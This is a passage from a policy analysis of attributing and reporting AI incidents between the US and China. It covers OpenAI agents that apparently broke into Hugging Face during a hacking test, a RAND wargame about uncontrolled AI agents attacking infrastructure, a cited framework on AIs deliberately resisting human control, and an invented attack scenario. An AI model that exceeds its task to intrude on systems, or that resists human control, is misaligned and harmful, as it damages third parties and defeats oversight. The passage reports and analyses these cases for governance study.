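In the last row, correctly identifying the model more than doubles the suspicion of an attack. In every row the suspicion stays above one in ten, the level at which the rival in the earlier example stops helping. So knowing the model would not be enough to make that rival help, and it would also need evidence about the instructions the system had received.

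OpenAI had such evidence in July. The investigators concluded that all or nearly all of the agents in the attack had started with tasks from the hacking test, and nobody seems to have told them to attack Hugging Face. But a foreign government could accept these findings and still complain that an American company had set its models to practise hacking with their safeguards off. An accident in such a programme looks worse than one involving a model that writes marketing copy. The DEFUSE proposal has the same effect in the argument over COVID-19.

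Whether an incident is an accident or an attack also affects how to contain the system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, from cases in which an AI deliberately resists human control. Automatic cut-offs suit the first kind, while the second calls for a planned series of increasingly strong measures. Gruetzemacher calls verifying that an incident has occurred crucial and very challenging, but the framework covers neither verification nor geopolitics, the two parts that a government suspicious of its rival would most need.

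### How Beijing responded

The Chinese government appears to have made no public statement about the intrusion into Hugging Face. The nearest official comments came two months later and were about AI risk in general. On 14 September 2026, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered a question about American AI companies that describe China's progress as a threat. He said that spreading "threat narratives" and competing maliciously would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to the Chinese state television report *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (朱 and 王, 2026). A day later, a Bloomberg reporter asked how China judged the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. Guo replied that China had noted the remarks of people in the American industry, according to 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026).

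Chinese state television was sharper in a post attacking Anthropic, published around the beginning of September. It asked, in a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, whether the United States should "not first investigate its own companies" before asking China to restrict its models, and it called for third-party audits. It did not accuse Washington of ordering an attack. Like the Chinese demands to inspect Fort Detrick, the post answered an American request for openness by asking the United States to go first. This demand had a much better basis, because OpenAI had by then publicly admitted an accident.

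The restraint over the Hugging Face incident is mildly encouraging, but China had lost nothing. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) notes that a Chinese model had helped with the defence. Beijing therefore had little to gain by disputing the account. If the agents had shut down a Chinese payment network, China's leaders would have had to answer to angry citizens, as American leaders did in the spring of 2020.

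The Center for American Progress wanted US officials to open their September talks with Chinese officials by giving a technical briefing on the incident and taking questions. That would have been an easy way to practise on a case in which neither government had accused the other. The briefing would not have let Chinese experts check the transcripts, but their questions would have shown US officials which records a suspicious government most wants to see.

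### Deciding before anyone knows

Eight days may be too long. RAND, an American research organisation, used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to study how officials might decide in the meantime. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the president's most senior national security advisers. In the first of two turns, they learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there were reports of similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

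In all four runs, the players argued about who was to blame because they wanted a very different response to each culprit. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, partly to stop China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close help against a rogue AI.

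Not knowing the cause could also push them towards force. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive and preventive action. This is worrying because an unexplained attack leaves people unsure what will come next. If Washington began moving ships towards Taiwan as a precaution, Beijing would have good reason to prepare for war, and would be unwilling to help when the cause turned out to be a rogue AI.

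The players also identified steps that they would take whatever the cause:

- strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications;
- isolate data centres that an attacker might have entered;
- make plans to disable dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

A government can do all of these things at home, without trusting or threatening anyone, so they are a reasonable way to gain time, although a rival might still misread sudden activity in military command systems. The players doubted whether the government could carry out some of the measures they wanted, and in every run they questioned whether the United States could shut down connected machines on a large scale at all. They also wanted faster ways to find out who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate, as well as a back channel to China, set up before the crisis,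 for discussing rogue AI.

The exercise shows a lot about what American officials and analysts would worry about, but it is weak evidence of what the two governments would do. Every player was on the American side, so nobody could answer for Beijing when the group considered calling it or mobilising against it. There were only about 50 players, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and seven were current or former senior officials. The organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs, and their report summarises notes from the discussions without giving the number of players who preferred each option.

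The game's biggest limit is that the organisers told players the source of the attack in the second turn. The players never had to persuade a sceptical president or China that the evidence was good enough, or decide what to do when the intelligence agencies disagreed, as they did over COVID-19. Establishing the source of the July intrusion took about a week, roughly the gap between the two turns, but only because the developer recognised its own agents and said so. RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to analyse and attribute the attack themselves. Adding a Chinese team that receives different evidence would probably be more informative.

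### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

AI can also create false evidence about what a rival has done. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military wrongly stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to act, CNN reported on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before US forces were due to intercept and board the ship, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

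Many outlets carried the story, but their coverage adds little confirmation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes it to CNN, which cited four anonymous sources, and Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) also relies on CNN. In the Huxiu commentary, which has the most dramatic version, the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, and aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and judged it baseless. The commentary adds that the Pentagon declined to comment and that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the matter. It is a reposted blog article that doesn't give a source for each detail, so its general outline is more reliable than its vivid details. The story broke two days before the talks that led to the incident channel,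 but neither government has publicly connected the two.

If American troops had boarded the ship, both governments could have established within hours what was in its hold, but it would have been much harder to establish why the troops were there. The evidence of a chatbot's mistake was in the analyst's records, inside a secret American system. To share it, Washington would have had to reveal how it used AI in intelligence work, and Beijing could have replied that a government looking for an excuse to board Chinese ships would tell the same story. Blaming the AI would also have been only partly accurate, because an analyst had trusted the chatbot and other people had passed the report on.

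The same kind of mistake could occur when officials try to find the source of an AI incident. Hugging Face used AI to work through its 17,000 events in hours, which it says would usually take days, and METR needed AI to read its transcripts. Investigators will probably have to use AI too when thousands of agents act at once. But a confident summary that named the wrong country could do more harm than having no answer, particularly if it reached people already inclined to believe it. The obvious protection is to have an experienced person check the summary against the original evidence before anyone acts on it. Someone had time to do that with the Chinese ship, but there might not be time in an attack that unfolded over minutes.

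## Whether the 2026 incident channel removes the obstacles seen in 2020

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government has yet said publicly what counts as an incident, how quickly it must report one or who will receive the warnings. China held back early COVID-19 data in January 2020 despite being under much more specific rules, so the channel will need more than detailed rules to work.

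### What the two governments agreed in Washington

The channel grew out of talks that the two presidents agreed to start when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao notes that their governments had held no official talks on AI for two years. On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent's talks with Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng also covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

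Xi Jinping's state visit followed from 23 to 25 September. It at first seemed to have ended without a formal agreement on AI, which is how Kelly and colleagues described it. Late on the Friday night, the White House published a fact sheet saying that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), is almost identical but keeps the term AI, although the White House said both leaders had agreed to the new one. Both texts also create a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

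Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define an incident. The American proposal had covered incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set one limit, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

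The details were probably still open a week later, when Brown reported that Bessent planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days after that speech, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development and as covering serious incidents involving each country's own models.

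### What the Shenzhen meeting added

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records Xi's call for closer coordination on AI safety but doesn't mention the incident channel.

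The main addition came from Bessent, who said a day later that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account has only the general wording about human control, and neither side has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). As worded, the pledge goes further than the one earlier understanding of this kind, from 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

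Keeping a person in the decision could leave time for a phone call before anyone retaliates. But it would not have prevented the near-boarding of the Chinese ship in spring 2026, because people made that decision after trusting a chatbot's report. A working line might have let an American officer ask what the ship was carrying, but the officer would first have had to doubt the report. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Chinese analysts treat the episode as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety.

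As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the channel is running. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The two militaries have separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

### Who would answer the call

Neither government has named the offices at each end of the channel. Bessent and He, who also handle trade, have conducted the talks so far. Both have direct access to their presidents, which would help in a crisis, but neither runs the agencies that would trace an intrusion or disconnect a data centre. The current tariff truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and a quarrel over tariffs might make both men slower to contact each other about an AI incident.

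The previous US–China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly partly because of who took part. Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks did not continue after the change of president in January 2025, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

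The flu laboratories that cooperated well over H7N9 in 2013 had kept working together through a change of president, probably because their staff were career scientists who exchanged viruses every year. The AI channel has no such staff yet. Ng reports that in Shenzhen, Trump assured Xi there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. Their friendship may be real, but a phone call between them in 2020 stopped the accusations for only about three weeks.

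### The channel beside the rules of 2020

The International Health Regulations required each state to keep a contact point that WHO could reach at any hour, and they specified what states had to report. The announced terms of the AI channel are much less detailed.

| | Health rules in force in January 2020 | AI channel, as announced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a state must report | Events that meet two of four conditions | "Incidents", with no definition |
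| Deadline | 24 hours after the government's assessment | None |
| Who takes the call | A named office in each country | Not announced |
| What must follow the first notice | Laboratory results, case numbers and, where possible, the source | Not announced |
| Outside help with the investigation | WHO offers it, and the state may refuse | Not announced |

China nearly met the deadline for its first notice in 2020, but it fell short on everything that was supposed to follow, including the genome, the evidence of spread between people and the patient records. An incident channel that requires nothing beyond the first notice might therefore produce about the same result as the health rules did, an early notice followed by a long wait for the details.

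An early notice could be more useful for an AI incident than it was for the virus, but only if it includes the addresses of the servers an attack is coming from. A hospital that has those addresses can block them the same day. The Wuhan notice of 31 December reported "pneumonia of unknown cause", which gave foreign laboratories nothing they could build a test from. A notice that reported only an AI incident would be about as useful.

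Supporters of the channel can fairly answer that its terms are unfinished and that modest aims are sensible. Before the September talks, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to agree at most on basic terms, such as what a frontier AI model is, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A Tsinghua scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and favours narrow steps, including joint or parallel practice scenarios and a way to communicate about incidents. The analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also saw most value in the working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating.

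### What it would cost to admit fault

Nothing announced so far would protect a government or company that reported its own accident. OpenAI came forward about the Hugging Face break-in, and several state attorneys general then investigated it. A Chinese company would have to fear its own government as well as foreign customers.

Keeping alerts confidential would help somewhat. Under the earlier reporting rule, with the same invented numbers, a state stayed silent if it thought the chance of others holding it liable was above 0.3. If confidentiality halved the state's loss of trade and travel, from 6 to 3, that limit would rise to 0.45. A promise that an alert is not an admission of fault could help more if it reduced the expected liability itself, and it would add only one sentence to an agreement. But confidentiality can also limit what an alert achieves. The heads of the two countries'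 disease-control agencies reportedly spoke by phone on 8 January 2020, but the call stayed private and little came of it.

US trade policy now discourages China from reporting incidents in a way it didn't in 2020. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent has also described Chinese models used in cyberattacks as "dangerous" and called America's lead the best defence against them. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model was running out of control on rented servers in another country, it would give Washington a good argument for restricting chip access and preserving America's lead. The negotiators left chip controls out of the September talks, which probably made agreement easier, but an alert could bring them back in.

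### Whether the companies would use it

The channel connects two governments, but in July 2026 neither would have had anything to report. OpenAI's leaders did not know for days that their agents had broken into Hugging Face. For a warning to reach Beijing, an engineer would have had to tell a manager, the company would have had to tell Washington, and Washington would have had to decide that the matter was serious enough.

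Domestic law covers part of this route. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Chinese rules from November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cyber incidents. Neither was written to supply information to a channel between the two governments. Bessent told Axios that Washington's reviews of advanced models are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene. A short legal deadline may not change much in China, since hospitals in Wuhan were also required to report immediately.

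Sometimes the first company to learn of an incident will be in the other country. Bessent mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese AI model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and said the incident had helped persuade Beijing of how powerful the technology was. In such a case, an American company may hold evidence that the Chinese government badly wants. The announced terms don't specify whether the company could use the channel to pass that evidence on, or whether its lawyers would let it.

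### Evidence, and the suspicion of copying

A warning can limit the damage from an incident, but resolving a dispute about its cause requires evidence. The planned exchanges on testing methods might help, because governments that evaluate models in similar ways could more easily agree on what test results mean. But neither side has promised to preserve records after an incident or share them with the other, and neither has mentioned a joint inquiry. Kratsios's objection to global governance would apply to an investigation by an international body like WHO, but not necessarily to one by the two countries alone.

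Chinese state television has made cooperation conditional on the two sides distinguishing real security threats from technological competition. This is reasonable in principle. An American alert about a Chinese open model could protect hospitals and also scare customers away from the model, and Beijing would want to know which of these Washington intended, though often it would be both. Agreeing on a definition of a security threat before any incident would help, because the two sides would then have to argue over what had happened rather than each other's motives.

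Washington, by contrast, worries about Chinese firms copying American models. American companies and officials accuse them of distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of doing this. The best evidence about an AI accident is the transcript of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a large set of such transcripts is also excellent material for training a rival model. If Beijing asked for the full transcripts after an American accident had damaged Chinese networks, Washington could suspect it of wanting them for Chinese developers. The patient records that China withheld in 2020 had no comparable commercial value.

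Limiting inspectors to a small sample of transcripts, which they read on the company's premises and can't take away, would reduce the danger of copying. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI in roughly this way. Neither government seems likely to admit the other's experts on those terms during a crisis unless it had done so before, over something minor.

### An invented first week

The following case is invented. On a Monday, AI agents operating from rented servers in a third country begin breaking into hospitals in the United States and payment companies in China. On Tuesday, an American security company finds that the agents run on a Chinese open model that somebody has modified, and the press reports this by Wednesday. The hosting company knows its customer only by a false name.

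| Day | If the pessimistic reading is right | If the preparedness reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Each government learns of its own break-ins and tells nobody | The Chinese contact sends the addresses of the servers and adds that the cause is unknown |
| Tuesday | Washington asks about the model. The Chinese official on duty has no authority to answer, and the developer keeps quiet | Washington asks how to recognise the modified model, and the developer's engineers reply through the channel |
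| Wednesday | American politicians call it a Chinese attack. Beijing tells Washington to investigate its own companies | Both governments announce that they are victims and have been in contact since Monday |
| Thursday and Friday | Washington asks the third country to preserve the servers, while Beijing asks it to shut them down | Both ask it to copy the disks and then disconnect the servers |
| Sunday | The agents are still spreading, and much of the evidence is gone | The agents are spreading more slowly, and investigators have the disks |

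The two versions diverge on Monday, before anyone knows about the Chinese model or has grounds to accuse anyone. They differ in whether an official in Beijing may send a list of addresses abroad without asking permission. The National Health Commission's order of 3 January 2020 would not have allowed this, and a new line would not change that by itself. The two governments would have to give the people at each end standing authority to pass on certain facts, and neither has announced such an arrangement.

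Even in the better version, nobody knows by Sunday who modified the model. On the preparedness reading, that answer can wait, because all the useful steps that week were possible without it. But the better version may not last. In 2020 the accusations grew as Americans died, so if patients were dying in the hospitals by the third week, politicians would have strong reasons to blame China whatever the contacts had achieved. The case also favors cooperation, because the agents hit both countries on the same day. If they had hit only American hospitals, Beijing would have had less to gain from sharing anything and more to fear from it.

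It isn't clear that the channel would apply. If it covers incidents involving each country's own models, as EconoTimes reports, China would presumably have to report this one. But the developer released the model publicly and has no record of what the unknown party did with it, so Beijing might learn of the incident from Washington. The third country, which has the servers, is not part of the arrangement. Incidents like this are plausible, since Bessent worries about Chinese models that are nearly as powerful as American ones and that people can use "anywhere in the world" without safeguards.

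### Whether a warning would be believed

The best argument for the channel is that governments can share and act on a warning without agreeing on the incident's origin. One government can pass on the addresses of hostile servers without knowing who is behind them, and the other can block them even if it suspects the first government was involved. The nuclear notification treaty that followed Chernobyl likewise does not address liability. Much of the harm of January 2020 came from a lack of warnings, and a plain statement that the disease was spreading between people would have been valuable even if the dispute over its source had been no different.

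However, the receiving government may suspect that a warning is a cover story. The usual fear, which the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua shares, is that a rival will mistake an accident for an attack. But a state that was attacking would want its target to mistake the attack for an accident. It could call early, express alarm and ask for details of the damage. The target might then hold back its response or reveal which intrusions it had found.

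A warning should reassure the receiver less the more often an attacker would send the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the receiver initially sees a 20% chance that the other state is attacking it, and thinks an innocent government would send a warning 60% of the time.

| Chance that an attacker would send such a warning | Suspicion after a warning | Suspicion if no warning comes |
|---|---|---|
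| 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 11% | 30% |
| 5% | 2% | 37% |

A vague call made after the damage is obvious belongs near the top of the table, because an attacker loses nothing by making it. A warning that arrives before the victim has noticed anything, with the information needed to shut the agents out, would ruin an attack, so it belongs near the bottom. Only this second kind of warning brings the suspicion well below one in ten, the level at which the rival in the earlier example stops helping. The cover-story objection is therefore rather weak against early, specific warnings, though it is strong against late, vague ones.

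Once a credible channel exists, silence starts to look suspicious, even though a government may be silent only because it doesn't know what has happened. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July 2026, Washington would have had no information to send for at least a week, and Beijing might have taken the silence as a sign of guilt. The two governments could reduce this danger by using the channel often for minor incidents, so that each learned how long the other usually takes to find out about its own companies' mistakes.
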